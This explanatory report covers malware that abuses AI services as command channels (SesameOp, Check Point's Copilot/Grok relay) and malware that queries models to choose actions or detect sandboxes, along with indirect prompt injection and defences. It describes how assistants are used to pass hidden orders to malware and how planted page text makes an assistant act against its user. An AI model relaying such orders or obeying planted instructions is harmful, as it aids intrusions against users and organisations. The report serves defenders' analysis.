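The SesameOp malware communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers used to build their own AI agents. OpenAI's servers stored information about each agent and its messages, and the attackers used this storage to communicate with the malware. They left a command there, and the malware collected it, carried it out and left the result in the same storage.

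Microsoft reported that the attackers' account had made only limited API calls and had not interacted with any of OpenAI's models. A spokesperson for the company said the same in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*, adding that "any web service could be abused in this way". Because no model was involved, SesameOp had more in common with the Google Sheets campaign than with attacks that use a chatbot to read web pages.

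Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and an account that the attackers were believed to have used. Because the malware contained the key, anyone who recovered a copy had a lead to the account. OpenAI could then examine the account's activity, and from this the companies established that the attackers had not used a model.

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, as planned, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. Any surviving copy of SesameOp that relies on the API can no longer fetch commands through it.

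OpenAI (2025) announced the Assistants API's closure date a year in advance and more than two months before Microsoft's public report of 3 November 2025, so the closure was not a response to that report. OpenAI explained that a newer service, the Responses API, now offered the same features, and it had said earlier that it would retire the Assistants API once the replacement caught up. Microsoft found the malware before the announcement, so OpenAI could already have known about it, but the published reason concerns the product and not its misuse.

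### Malware that only imitates AI traffic

Two weeks after Microsoft's report, Akamai published *What We Do In The Shadow (AI)* (Gilvarg, 2025), which described malware whose requests resembled calls to an AI model but went to a server on Tencent Cloud. According to Gilvarg, there could in theory have been a model behind that server, but the resemblance was camouflage. The case provides no evidence that a real AI service carried any of the messages.

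The malware was real and gave its operator full control of an infected computer. Akamai also found related versions from May and September 2025, which contacted a different server. Akamai's researchers found the file while looking for new uses of AI models in malware, as part of a service for customers. They did not name a victim.

Examining the requests revealed the disguise. Akamai compared them with traffic to 151 AI addresses in its customers' data. Those addresses all received requests of a broadly similar form, but the malware's requests had a different one. An organisation that could see only the destination would also have had a clue, because its filter would have recorded a Tencent address rather than a known AI provider's.

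Gilvarg's conclusion describes the malicious traffic as "destined for legitimate LLM services" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots), which contradicts the analysis earlier in the same article. The destination matters because defenders can block the attacker's server in this case without interrupting anyone's use of AI, whereas blocking Check Point's relay on the network means blocking Copilot or Grok.

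A criminal known as bandcampro probably tried a similar disguise in spring 2026. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that he controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. Researchers at the security company TrendAI thought he had probably designed the traffic to blend in with requests to AI services. He also used Google's AI agent, Gemini CLI, to set up and run his server. However, the agent worked on the attacker's side, and the infected computers collected their orders from the server.

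These two cases suggest that real attackers already regard AI traffic as useful cover, which supports part of Check Point's argument. They are weaker evidence of how well the cover works, since researchers identified the malware both times.

### What Check Point added

The table compares the 2023 demonstration and the two malware reports of November 2025 with Check Point's test.

| Case | Date | Demonstration or real attack | What the AI service did | Credential needed | How it was or could be stopped |
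|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RatGPT | August 2023 | Demonstration | ChatGPT opened the researchers' page through a plugin and passed on the order | ChatGPT access tokens | OpenAI could close the account or remove the plugin |
| SesameOp | Found July 2025, published November 2025 | Real attack | OpenAI's Assistants API stored the messages; no model was involved | OpenAI API key | OpenAI disabled a key and an account, and later closed the whole API |
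| Malware reported by Gilvarg | November 2025, with related versions from May and September | Real malware, no victim named | Nothing; the malware imitated AI traffic | None for an AI service | Networks can block the attacker's server, and the cloud company can remove it |
| Check Point Research's relay | February 2026 | Demonstration | Copilot and Grok opened the researchers' page and passed on the order | None | Microsoft changed Copilot's web fetching; providers can block the page or restrict anonymous use |

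Before Check Point's demonstration, Beckerich and colleagues had sent commands and replies through a chatbot that opened an outside page, and the attackers behind SesameOp had used an AI company's servers in a real intrusion. Check Point's main addition in February 2026 was anonymous access, as its program needed neither ChatGPT tokens nor an API key. Check Point also showed that the relay worked through the built-in browsing of two widely available assistants, whereas the 2023 chatbot relay had depended on finding a suitable plugin.

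Anonymous access makes an attack easier to prepare, because the attacker does not have to register, pay or steal a credential. It also makes the attack harder to investigate. OpenAI could trace the key in SesameOp to an account, whereas malware using Check Point's relay would give investigators only the address of the attacker's page.

The Hacker News wrote that revoking keys and suspending accounts is "useless" against malware that needs neither. Check Point said only that anonymous access makes these measures less effective.

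When there is no credential to revoke, how much defenders lose depends partly on how quickly they would have used one to stop the attacker. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet that used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to AI models and lasted about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. SesameOp made only limited calls, and OpenAI disabled its key after Microsoft found the malware and shared its findings. Revoking credentials therefore seems most useful against attackers who generate a lot of traffic, and a command channel can generate very little.

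### Has anyone used the relay in a real attack?

Check Point wrote in February 2026 that it had "not observed threat actors exploiting this technique in active campaigns". It did not explain how it had looked for such campaigns or how many networks it could observe. The statement is still useful, because Check Point had an interest in drawing attention to the technique and would probably have mentioned a real case.

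No confirmed case appears to have become public by early December 2026 either. Several later reports describe malware that uses AI models for advice. The botnet that Arghire covered in September uses Grok in this way, and TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries several models before it acts. In October, Antipov's *Хакеры встроили ChatGPT во вредонос. За работу ИИ может платить заражённый компьютер* (2026) reported on NIK C2, which can query a model with someone else's API key. None of these reports is a sighting of Check Point's technique, in which the assistant only passes on what the attacker has written.

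*Living off the AI*, published by the security company Darktrace on 12 November 2026, is closer to the subject but is another demonstration. It showed that memory stores in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could serve as a covert command channel. This is further evidence that AI products can carry an attacker's messages, but not that attackers use a public chat page to do it.

#### What investigators have found instead

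Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews the security company's own cases from 2 July 2025 to 29 June 2026. Staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI. Sophos confirmed 34 of them as hostile activity and added four from other investigations, for a total of 38. Another 25 of the tagged cases were harmless developer tools that had set off alerts.

In 30 of the 38 cases, the attackers impersonated AI software, for example with fake installers for Claude. Sophos does not describe any of the 38 as using an AI service to carry commands. One attacker used another trusted service, the workplace messaging platform Slack. A human developer built that malware with help from an AI coding agent, and Sophos's software detected its behaviour as soon as it reached a monitored computer.

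This is some evidence that the relay was not common, but the sample is small. If one in 20 AI-related incidents had used an AI service as a command channel, a random set of 38 would contain none about 14% of the time. The set was also not random, since it came from one company's customers and mostly from cases that someone had already connected with AI. An investigator who mistook the relay's traffic for an employee using Copilot might never have tagged the case as AI-related. Only about the last four months of the period came after Check Point's publication.

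The bandcampro case shows what one attacker did when he needed a new channel. In March 2026, about five weeks after Check Point published its report, firewalls and antivirus software were blocking his connections. He had a capable AI agent to help him rebuild, and he moved to another server of his own. He may never have heard of the relay, and his choice is weak evidence of what other attackers would do. It does show that conventional methods were still good enough for an attacker with the newest tools.

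#### What an absence of reports can show

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against widespread use than against rare use. Widespread malware tends to reach researchers, who analyze it and find out which services it contacts. The file Akamai examined was already marked as malicious on VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files, and Akamai's team was looking for malware that used AI in new ways. Dozens of large campaigns using Copilot or Grok as a relay would probably have attracted the same attention.

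A careful espionage group could keep its malware out of public reports for years, as Turla did with the Gmail version of ComRAT. Publication also takes time. Microsoft found SesameOp in July 2025, months into an intrusion, and reported it that November. Less than ten months had passed between Check Point's report and early December 2026, so an attacker who adopted the relay that spring could easily still be undiscovered or not yet publicly reported.

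**Example – How many hidden campaigns could there be?**

Suppose, for illustration, that each campaign using the relay had a 10% chance of being found and reported by December 2026, independently of the others. The chance that no campaign would be reported is 90% if there was one campaign, about 35% if there were ten, and about 0.5% if there were 50.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of discovery. If each campaign had a 2% chance of being discovered, there would be about a 36% chance that 50 campaigns would all go unreported. Nobody has published an estimate of that chance for the relay, so the lack of reports cannot reliably show how often attackers have used it.

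An absence of attacks could have several explanations. Attackers may find the relay too unreliable, as Beckerich and colleagues' experience would suggest, but this could change as assistants become more dependable. They may also be satisfied with services such as Slack and Google Sheets, though they could become less so if defenders get better at monitoring those services. Or Microsoft's change to Copilot may have closed that route before anyone adopted it.

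Microsoft and xAI are best placed to find out whether anyone used the relay before Check Point reported it, but Check Point does not say whether either company searched its records. How far back such a search could go would depend on how long the companies keep records of anonymous sessions.

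## Service abuse and who can prevent it

Check Point Research classed its relay as service abuse, the harmful use of a feature that is working as designed. Service abuse differs from a software vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's makers meant to prevent, and from prompt injection, in which planted text makes an AI system act against its user. Who can fix a problem depends largely on which of the three it is.

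### Abuse, flaws and planted instructions

In the demonstration, the user of Copilot and Grok was the researchers' own program, and both assistants carried out the requests it sent. Neither assistant deceived anyone, and the researchers did not need an error in Microsoft's or xAI's code.

The researchers controlled both the page and the program, so this was not prompt injection, even though the page contained an instruction planted for an AI system to read. In prompt injection, the person who plants the text is working against the person using the assistant.

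*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker never talks to the assistant. Instead, the attacker leaves instructions in material that someone else's assistant is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email. The researchers showed that text on a web page could change the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when someone used it to read that page. Possible results included theft of the person's data and false summaries.

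Greshake and colleagues also warned that an assistant under an attacker's influence could collect new instructions from the attacker's server. In their scenario, the assistant itself follows the instructions and its user is the victim. Check Point's relay differs in that the assistant passes on text to malware, which follows the instructions in it.

Criminals have also used AI services to deceive people directly. The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware* describes a technique that the security company Push Security reported in 2026 and named LLMShare. ChatGPT and Claude let users publish a conversation at a web address. Attackers publish conversations that look like outage notices, installation guides or Apple support pages, and buy search advertisements that link to them. Visitors who follow the instructions install malware.

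These lures are service abuse too, because the sharing feature works as intended, but they depend on tricking a person. They also come earlier in an attack. A shared chat helps to infect a computer, whereas Check Point's relay carries orders to one that malware has already infected. In both cases the attacker benefits from an address that people and security tools trust.

Check Point Research later found a real flaw in ChatGPT. InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT που επέτρεπε πρόσβαση* (2026) describes a hidden channel between ChatGPT sessions that belonged to different accounts. In the researchers' demonstration, an attacker's session got the victim's ChatGPT to retrieve information from a connected Gmail account and pass it on, while the victim's conversation looked normal. The attack needed no malware or stolen password. OpenAI had designed those sessions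 to stay isolated from each other, but the system failed to enforce that isolation. A malicious prompt could start the attack, so one incident can combine a vulnerability with planted instructions.

| Case | Did the AI service work as designed? | Who was deceived? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay through Copilot and Grok | Yes, apart from safeguards that did not stop the exchange | Nobody using the assistant | Service abuse |
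| SesameOp | Yes | Nobody using the service | Service abuse |
| Instructions planted on a web page | The assistant followed the wrong person's instructions | The assistant's user | Prompt injection |
| Shared chats that offer malware | Yes | The person who opened the chat | Service abuse combined with a trick |
| Channel between ChatGPT accounts | No, isolation between accounts failed | The account holder | Software vulnerability |

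TechRadar's *Microsoft warns a key OpenAI API is being exploited to launch cyberattacks* made the same distinction about SesameOp, describing the malware's channel as abuse of a built-in capability, not a vulnerability in OpenAI's platform.

Classifying the relay as service abuse rather than a vulnerability is debatable. Both assistants had safeguards against obviously malicious requests, and a safeguard that fails to stop an attack has arguably not worked as designed. Check Point Research contrasts service abuse only with "a traditional memory corruption bug", which is one kind of vulnerability, although the company blog rules out traditional software vulnerabilities in general. Even so, an assistant with better safeguards would still perform its basic function of opening pages and reporting their contents.

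### Why no single patch removes the problem

When a company finds a vulnerability, it can usually work out what the software should have done and fix the code. The same attack stops working once customers install the fix. OpenAI could in principle fix the channel between accounts this way, since no customer needs one account to send secret messages to another.

The relay has no equivalent fix. It uses Copilot's ability to open a page and report what it contains, and an employee who wants a summary of a supplier's terms uses that feature in much the same way. Microsoft could stop the abuse by removing the feature from Copilot, but that would also end its legitimate use. Anything less is a compromise over who may use the feature, how often and for which pages.

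Each provider also has to make that compromise for itself. A change to Copilot does not affect Grok or an assistant that another company releases next year. Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), an article on a little-known technology site, says that "Microsoft patched Copilot". "Patched" suggests that Microsoft closed a security hole, which no one has shown.

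Prompt injection also has no simple patch, but for a different reason. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026), which summarises a Check Point report, explains that language models process instructions and data as a single stream of text, so they cannot reliably distinguish a page's contents from their user's instructions. If engineers solved this problem completely, assistants would stop following instructions in strangers' web pages, but they could still relay the contents of those pages to malware that requested them.

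Defences against prompt injection and against the relay can rest on opposite assumptions. Protection against prompt injection treats the user as the person to protect and the page as the threat. A warning that a page looks suspicious may save an employee from a mistake. In the relay, the user is the attacker's program, so a warning to the user would not prevent the abuse.

### What Microsoft and xAI did

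The researchers did not say when they reported their findings to Microsoft and xAI, so it is unclear how long either company had to respond before publication.

Check Point is the only source for the change to Copilot's web fetching. Microsoft's public statement, as Punto Informatico reproduces it, does not mention it. In the statement, Microsoft recommends defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case one fails. Microsoft said these layers help prevent the initial infection and limit what an attacker can do afterwards.

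This advice is sound, but all of it is for customers. The statement does not mention any part Microsoft played in preventing the relay, even though, according to Check Point, the company had already changed its own product.

xAI had not commented publicly on any changes to Grok when Intelligibberish covered the story in February 2026, and no later reply appears to have become public.

#### Can people still use the assistants without an account?

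Microsoft may have tightened anonymous access to Copilot, but this is unconfirmed. In an undated post on Microsoft's community forum, *Copilot on Edge Android InPrivate Now Requires Sign‑In*, a user complained that Copilot's website had begun to require a login in a private window on an Android phone, and asked whether Microsoft had removed guest access on purpose or by mistake. The post describes only one person's experience on one kind of device, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced such a change.

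Microsoft released an updated Copilot app for the web, computers and phones on 18 August 2026. It told users that the sign-in experience might change and described what would happen to people with personal, work or school accounts, but did not mention visitors without an account. Microsoft promised that people could keep chatting for free, though it could still require them to log in.

xAI has restricted other parts of Grok. In January 2026, the month before Check Point's report, it limited image generation to paying subscribers, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent, as Fortune (2026) reported. In March, according to Futurism's *Chopping Grok*, Grok stopped answering questions that free users asked in posts on the social network X. Neither change concerned the chat page on Grok's own website, which Check Point had used.

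Nobody has published a repeat of Check Point's test on Copilot or Grok, so it is unknown whether the relay would still work on either service.

### What a provider can change

Check Point's relay depended on anonymous access and an assistant that would open a page the visitor chose. A provider can interrupt the relay by removing one of these, but either change would also inconvenience ordinary users.

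#### Requiring a login

Check Point Research recommends that AI providers require users to log in, which gives the provider an account to investigate and close. On its company blog, Check Point asks only for "clearer guardrails for anonymous usage".

Providers had reasons for letting people use their assistants without logging in. OpenAI dropped the login requirement for the free version of ChatGPT in April 2024, at least in some markets. Willison's *Start using ChatGPT instantly* quotes its aim to "make AI accessible to anyone curious about its capabilities". A compulsory login would turn away some of those people. It would also attach a name or email address to questions people might prefer to ask anonymously, such as those about an illness or a debt. The Copilot user on Microsoft's forum wanted guest access simply to keep conversations separate.

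A login requirement makes attackers leave something an investigator can trace, but it does not keep determined attackers out, since ComRAT, GRIDTIDE and SesameOp all relied on accounts. When xAI limited image generation to subscribers, having their card details on file made users easier to identify in theory, but Fortune reported that experts, regulators and victims did not regard the restriction as a solution.

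A provider can also limit what anonymous visitors can do. OpenAI blocked a wider range of requests in the login-free version of ChatGPT, and in August 2025 xAI reserved its newest free model for people who had signed in. Providers could restrict page fetching in the same way, so that anyone could chat but only account holders could have the assistant open an address they supplied. Malware without an account could then no longer use the assistant as a relay. This seems better than requiring a login for everything because casual users would lose only one feature, though someone who just wanted a quick summary of a web page would have to sign in.

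#### Restricting which pages the assistant opens

ChatGPT already checks whether an address is in an independent index of the public web before opening it automatically. Such a rule mostly inconveniences people who want to open unusual pages, such as a price list a supplier posted that morning or a draft a colleague shared by link. It would hurt small and new websites more than large ones.

A page's presence in an index also doesn't show that the page is trustworthy, because it shows that the page is public but gives little information about who wrote it or why. Refusing only pages already known to be malicious would hardly affect honest users, but somebody has to find and report each page first.

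#### Limiting automated use

Providers can limit how many requests a visitor makes, or ask visitors to prove they are human. Both measures affect people as well as programs. The puzzles used to check for humans take time and can be difficult for people with poor eyesight, and a request limit is hard to set.

**Example – A limit that an office has to share**

Suppose 200 people in an office share one internet address, and 40 of them each ask an assistant to summarise two pages a day without signing in. The provider sees 80 requests a day from that address. Malware on a computer elsewhere that asks for a page every hour makes 24 requests a day.

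A daily limit of 100 requests per address affects neither the office, which requests 80 summaries, nor the malware, which sends 24 requests. To interrupt the malware, the provider has to set the limit below 24. At a limit of 20, the office loses 60 summaries, while the malware still receives 20 replies before the limit stops it for the day.

The numbers are invented, but the difficulty arises because a command channel needs so little traffic. Limits are better at preventing heavy use, such as copying large amounts of stolen data, than at preventing the delivery of a short command.

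#### Giving organisations a record of fetched pages

Check Point Research also wants providers to give businesses a better view of the outside addresses that AI models open, and more control over them. A company could then check those addresses against its own records of dangerous domains, as it does for pages that employees open themselves.

A provider can fairly easily give a company records of the pages its staff read through an AI assistant when they use work accounts, because it knows which organisation each account belongs to. This is much harder for the anonymous sessions in Check Point's test. Microsoft or xAI would have to match visitors to an employer by their network address, and the employer would then receive a list of pages its staff had read in conversations they thought were private. An employee who had asked about a trade union or a medical clinic would have good reason to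 object. A company that wants such records would do better to block the public site and offer its staff a work version.

#### Recognising stolen documents

Another proposal would have AI services look for stolen documents. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations hide an identifier in the text of their sensitive files, or in realistic decoy documents placed among the real ones. When somebody submits a document to an AI service, a filter looks for an identifier before the model reads the text. If the filter finds one, the service can refuse the document or raise an alert. The identifier is part of the text, so it can survive copying and pasting.

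The New York University researchers recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and routine cleaning of the text. When they deliberately tried to destroy the identifiers, 97% of those in the best-protected decoys survived, though a poor combination of marking methods could reduce that figure to zero. The simpler marks for existing documents reliably survived routine cleaning but not deliberate attempts to destroy them. The filter never flagged an unmarked document as marked. In a simulated ransomware attack directed by a language model, the filter blocked the marked files while the malware was still surveying the computer and had not encrypted anything.

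This approach targets malware that uses a model to read the documents it has found. It would not have detected Check Point's test program, which sent no documents. AI providers also have to install the filter, so it offers no protection on services that do not use it or on models that the attacker runs privately. An employee who pastes a marked report into an outside assistant to shorten it would also trigger the filter, which is a modest but intended inconvenience.

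### What an organisation can do

An organisation cannot redesign Copilot or Grok, but it controls the computers on which the malware would have to run, and can take most of the useful measures there.

#### Preventing the first infection

Installing software updates promptly, filtering email and running security software on each computer reduce the risk of infection, whether the malware would have used Copilot, Gmail or a rented server. A small firm with little money for security gets more from these measures than from trying to analyse its AI traffic.

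Attackers now use people's interest in AI to get into their systems, as the shared chats show. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Creates New Opportunities for Attackers* reports on a talk that Microsoft's incident responders gave in June 2026 about a campaign called JustAskJacky. Its victims downloaded what looked like an AI assistant. The program appeared to work normally and carried valid digital signatures, but it also installed a backdoor, which gives an attacker continuing access. In one organisation, Microsoft's team found it only because they were there to investigate something else.

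Meaghan Bradshaw, one of the responders, said that her team often advises customers to review nonstandard applications on their computers and remove those without a business need. The review requires only a list of what the organisation meant to install, so nobody has to recognise malware.

#### Approving particular AI services

Independent analysts who spoke to CSO Online about Check Point's report advised against blocking AI altogether. Sunil Varkey, a cybersecurity analyst, recommended listing every AI tool in use and then setting a policy for approving them. Sakshi Grover of the market research firm IDC said companies were "more exposed than many realize" if they allowed unrestricted access to public AI sites without inspection, identity controls or good logs.

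An approved list of AI services makes unapproved traffic easier to interpret. If a company approves the work version of Copilot and blocks Grok and the public Copilot site, malware cannot use either route that Check Point tested, and each blocked attempt leaves a record to check. Most of those attempts will come from curious employees. The list also gives staff a safe place to get AI software, which makes fake installers less appealing.

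Such a list works only if the approved tools are good enough for the job, because staff who have no acceptable option tend to find their own. Mary Asaolu, another of Microsoft's responders, advised organisations to give employees a clear route to safe adoption as well as warnings.

#### Logging which programs contact AI services

When the network records a visit to Copilot, endpoint security software can add the name of the program that made it. CSO Online's analysts suggested rules that detect a sequence of events. For example, a rule could flag an unfamiliar program that contacts an AI service and then starts running commands.

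Advice given after the SesameOp discovery also applies here. TechRadar listed checking firewall logs, turning on the protection that stops malware from disabling security software, and setting endpoint tools to block threats instead of only reporting them. Automatic blocking carries some risk for companies whose programmers use AI agents, because a new agent may behave enough like malware to be stopped mid-task. A company can reduce that risk by registering approved agents.

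#### Products that inspect AI traffic

Check Point says AI Security, the product it recommends in its blog post, can block malicious communication through AI services. Neither the post nor the technical report describes a test of the product against the relay, although the researchers had a working relay.

Check Point also has a commercial relationship with Microsoft. It announced in a press release that it was adding its security controls to Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for AI agents, and its chief product officer described the work as a joint effort. Copilot Studio is separate from the public chatbot in the demonstration, and nothing suggests that the relationship affected the findings. But Check Point gains when customers worry about AI traffic, so its advice to inspect that traffic needs support from people who do not sell inspection tools.

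Grover and Varkey both favour closer monitoring, and Grover also recommends investing in platforms that combine data from networks, cloud services, user accounts and applications. These are professional opinions, and neither analyst reported testing such a platform on Check Point's relay. An organisation considering a purchase could ask the seller to demonstrate detection on a harmless test and show how many false alarms the product raises in a normal week.

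#### Including AI traffic in investigations

Check Point advises organisations to include AI traffic when they search for hidden intruders and respond to incidents. In practice, an investigator who finds malware would check whether it had contacted an AI service, and would not dismiss those connections as somebody using Copilot. The AI provider may be able to match the dates and times of the connections to its own records and identify the page that its servers fetched.

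A company that deletes its connection logs after 30 days would lose its records of the beginning of an intrusion as long as the SesameOp one, and possibly the evidence of which other computers were involved.

Blocking the assistant's own domain works against this kind of channel, although Intelligibberish told organisations that blocking domains would not. During an incident, a company may reasonably accept a day without Copilot while it looks for other infected machines. If the investigators are confident that they have found every infected machine, isolating those machines is less disruptive.

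## Malware that asks an AI model what to do

An assistant that can repeat text from a web page to malware can also answer the malware's questions. Check Point Research therefore also claimed that malware could use the same connection to describe the infected computer to an AI model and ask whether the machine was worth further effort and what to do next.

Check Point did not test this forecast in its demonstration, but the forecast can be compared with real malware that queries AI models. Other security companies published some analyses of such malware before February 2026 and more afterwards.

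### Messenger and adviser

AI-driven malware queries an AI model while it runs and acts on the answer. Malware written with a chatbot's help is not AI-driven if the finished program never contacts a model.

Malware can use an AI service to relay what the attacker has written, or to get answers that the model generates itself.

Malware can use an AI service to relay messages without using it to help decide what to do, and vice versa. SesameOp used OpenAI's servers only to relay messages, and no model was involved. In Check Point's demonstration, a model read the web page, but the service was still only a relay because the researchers had already chosen the command. Malware could instead ask a model which files look valuable and then send them to an ordinary server that the attacker rents. In that case, a filter that blocked the attacker's server could still keep the files from leaving.

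If a provider blocks an assistant that malware uses only to relay messages, the attacker loses contact with the malware, at least until they find another route. Malware that uses a model to decide what to do may still have a working command channel and instructions of its own after it loses access to the model. However, this use may be easier for the provider to notice, because the malware has to send the model a description of somebody's computer and a question about it, whereas a relayed message may contain only a few words that mean little out of context.

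### Where the model runs

AI-driven malware can query a remote model over the internet or carry a small model with it. Check Point Research describes advantages and drawbacks of both.

Using a remote model keeps the malware small and gives the attacker more flexibility. But the malware then depends on a network connection, and its queries leave traces that defenders can look for. If it uses an API key, the provider can cancel the key. Check Point connects its forecast to the relay on this last point, since anonymous access would leave no key to cancel.

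If the malware carries its own model, no AI company can observe the questions or the answers. But the model makes the program much larger and harder to update, and it uses more of the computer's memory and processing power.

Check Point Research expects most attackers to choose remote models, because attackers generally prefer small programs. They could also run a model on their own server, which would hide the questions from AI companies too. But the infected computer would have to contact that server, directly or through a relay, and a network filter can block a direct connection.

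### What Check Point predicted

Criminals who infect thousands of computers cannot examine each one by hand. Check Point Research expects them to have AI models sort the computers, so that they can give their own attention to company servers and use home computers only to mine cryptocurrency.

Models could sort files in the same way, for theft or for ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Check Point cites a 2022 test by a Splunk researcher in which some kinds of ransomware encrypted about 100 gigabytes in minutes. An attacker who encrypted only the most valuable files could finish even sooner, and security software that reacts only after many files have changed might not respond in time. Ordinary ransomware is already fast, so the extra speed would matter less than having less visible activity. But the malware would have to examine the files before ranking them, and sending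 their details to a remote model would create additional traffic.

The researchers also expect models to help malware recognise analysis systems. Security companies run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. Much malware already checks for signs of a sandbox and stays inactive if it finds them. A model could judge whether a computer is a sandbox from a general description of it, which would leave analysts with less to observe.

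Check Point expected attackers to adopt these methods widely "in the near future" but gave no date. It also acknowledged that the practical impact of AI-driven malware was still limited. The existing examples were "largely experimental", gave inconsistent results, or did things that ordinary programmed rules could easily do.

**Example – Choosing a computer with a rule or a model**

Suppose an attacker wants to know which infected computers a company uses to make payments. A simple rule can check whether a computer belongs to a company network and has accounting software installed. The rule needs no AI and gives the same result every time.

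A model could do better than a fixed rule if the only clue were in ordinary language, such as a Portuguese email signature identifying the user as the treasurer's assistant. The rule would miss it unless its author had anticipated that wording. Whether AI-driven malware is an advance therefore depends on how often attackers need this kind of judgement.

### What AI-driven malware has done so far

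The table covers five kinds of malware that researchers described between 2025 and October 2026.

| Malware | What the model did | Use against real victims | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Wrote commands for collecting documents and data | Yes, by a Russian state-backed group | API of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face |
| PROMPTFLUX | Helped the malware try to change its own code | None confirmed; experimental | Gemini API key |
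| CLOSEDQUORUM | Chose the next action from a short list | None confirmed | API keys for up to four AI providers |
| RatHat | Interpreted what was on a phone's screen | Aimed at the public; number of victims unclear | An unnamed, popular AI assistant |
| NIK C2 | Analysed stolen data when the operator asked | Live server found; no named victim | OpenAI API key, possibly the victim's own |

#### PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX

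Google had found AI-driven malware before Check Point made its forecast. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 5 November 2025, reported that attackers had moved over the previous year from using AI for productivity to deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations.

PROMPTSTEAL is the best evidence for that statement. According to Google Cloud, investigators found APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, using this data-stealing program in June 2025. The attackers had decided that the malware should collect documents and data, and the model generated the commands to do it. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported the same malware in July under the name LAMEHUG. TechSpot writes that CERT-UA linked it to a phishing campaign, and that the malware got its commands through Hugging Face from a version of Qwen, a Chinese model.

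PROMPTFLUX was at an earlier stage. Larsen, who works on the Google team that published the report, calls PROMPTFLUX experimental in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* and writes that it used Google's Gemini model to "attempt" self-modification and avoid detection. The malware carried its own API keys, according to Field Effect's *Google Threat Intelligence Group reports on adversaries weaponizing AI tools*, so Google could cancel them.

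Some coverage did not clearly distinguish between the two. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) presented them and a third example, PROMPTLOCK, as a notable first. But *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) notes that PROMPTLOCK turned out to be an academic proof of concept.

Google described a similar program, HONESTCUE, in February 2026, the same month as Check Point's report. HONESTCUE used Gemini to write code for a later stage of an infection. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google had not linked it to any attack and thought that one person or a small group was testing it.

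In all three of the Google cases from outside a university, the model wrote or rewrote code for a task the attacker had already chosen. It did not select victims or decide which files to steal.

#### CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, gives its models a larger role. It asks up to four commercial models to vote on its next action and then carries out the winning choice. It needs no further orders from a person or from the attacker's server. Fetterman (2026), a researcher at Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, describes it in *The Closed Quorum*.

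The models choose from a short list that the malware's author wrote. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) gives the options as stealing data, inserting code into another program, and keeping the malware on the computer. An ordinary program could work through those actions in a fixed order, so Check Point's remark about programmed rules applies here as it does to the x47.c botnet's use of Grok.

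Fetterman could not confirm that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. The copy his team examined had placeholders instead of API keys. The researchers worked out the voting process by studying the code and never saw the whole system run. But they connected the developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud, which makes it unlikely that CLOSEDQUORUM was an academic experiment.

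The design makes the malware depend on AI companies. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* lists refusals, usage limits, badly formed answers and closed accounts as things that could slow or stop an attack. CLOSEDQUORUM also reports its results through Discord, a chat platform, so defenders can look for an unfamiliar program that contacts Discord and sends similar requests to several AI services within a short time. Either behavior could be innocent, but few legitimate programs are likely to do both and also tamper with other programs.

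#### RatHat

RatHat attacks Android phones. According to Digital Trends, researchers at the mobile security company Zimperium found that it sends a description of the phone's screen to a popular AI assistant and asks what the text and buttons mean. The answer helps the malware navigate the phone.

A model may do this task better than a fixed rule. Phones differ in language, layout and software version, and a rule that looks for a button in one place will fail when a manufacturer moves it. But much of the harm Digital Trends describes comes from older methods, such as showing fake login screens for banking apps, recording the screen and intercepting one-time codes.

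RatHat spreads through text messages and advertisements that lead to fake download pages. The victim has to install an app from outside Google's official store, and the malware then abuses Android's accessibility settings, which exist to help people with disabilities use their phones. Refusing to install the app or to give it accessibility access would prevent the infection, whichever model the malware uses. Digital Trends does not name the assistant or say whether the malware needs an account or key to use it.

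#### NIK C2

*NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a set of tools that leave the decisions to a person. An attacker can use them to control an infected Windows computer, steal passwords and record what the victim types. The attacker can also use the victim's computer to send an OpenAI model a question about the stolen data and get the answer back.

The malware uses OpenAI's service only for advice and receives its orders from the attacker's own servers. A network filter that blocks those servers can therefore interrupt the operation even if the company allows all traffic to OpenAI.

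Raghuprasad found an active server and several versions of the malware, and concluded with moderate confidence that it was fully functional. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for CLOSEDQUORUM, but a working server does not show how many people the attackers have harmed, if any.

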